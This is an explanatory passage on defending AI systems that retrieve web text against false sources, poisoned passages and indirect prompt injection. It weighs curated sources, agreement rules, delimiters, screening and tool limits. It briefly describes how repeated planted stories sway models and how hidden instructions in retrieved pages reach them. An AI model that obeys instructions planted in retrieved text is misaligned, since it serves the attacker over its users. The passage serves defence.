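The most direct defence against false sources is to restrict a system's searches to an approved collection, or to exclude sites with a record of publishing falsehoods. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims that supports the use of selected evidence. But these restrictions can also exclude useful sources. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about a conspiracy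 theory whose only existing debunking was in Turkish. A system restricted to well-known English-language sites would have missed it.

Requiring several sources to agree helps only if they are independent. If three independent sources are each wrong 10% of the time, at least two are wrong in 2.8% of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If all three copied the same report, and that report is wrong 10% of the time, the figure is 10%. Models do not reliably distinguish independent sources from copies. In experiments by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, they tended to follow whichever side had more passages, so a network could sway them by publishing the same story many times. An agreement rule also rejects true facts that appear in only one place, such as a dissertation's catalogue entry.

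Adding documents can make a model less likely to follow correct text as well as false text. In *ClashEval*, four additional documents lowered GPT-4o's rate of following false text over a correct memory from 58% to 38%, but they also lowered Claude Opus's rate of accepting correct text over a wrong memory from 90% to 78%. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines passages in a way that limits how far planted ones can shift the result. Its goal is to minimize successful attacks while keeping accuracy above a chosen level, because a system could otherwise defeat every attack by refusing to answer.

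Defences against hidden instructions try to separate the user's request from retrieved text, such as web pages. A language model receives both as text in the same context window. Ordinary computers can mark parts of memory as data, so that the processor will not run anything stored there. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats an equivalent for language models as an open research problem. Developers can put markers around retrieved text or tell the model not to follow instructions in it, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that these measures do not create a hard security boundary.

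Other defences screen retrieved text for suspicious content, repeat the user's request after that text, or give the agent only the tools it needs for the task. A screening program may reject harmless pages, and an agent with fewer tools may not be able to finish the task. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) therefore measures how many tasks an agent completes when it is under attack and when it is not.

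Training can also help. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no success rate for attacks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends several layers of defence, because each can catch attacks that another misses. Limiting what the agent can do is especially useful against hidden instructions, because it reduces the damage even when the model is fooled. It doesn't help with a false passage in an otherwise ordinary page, because there is no instruction to block and the model can repeat the false claim without using any tools.
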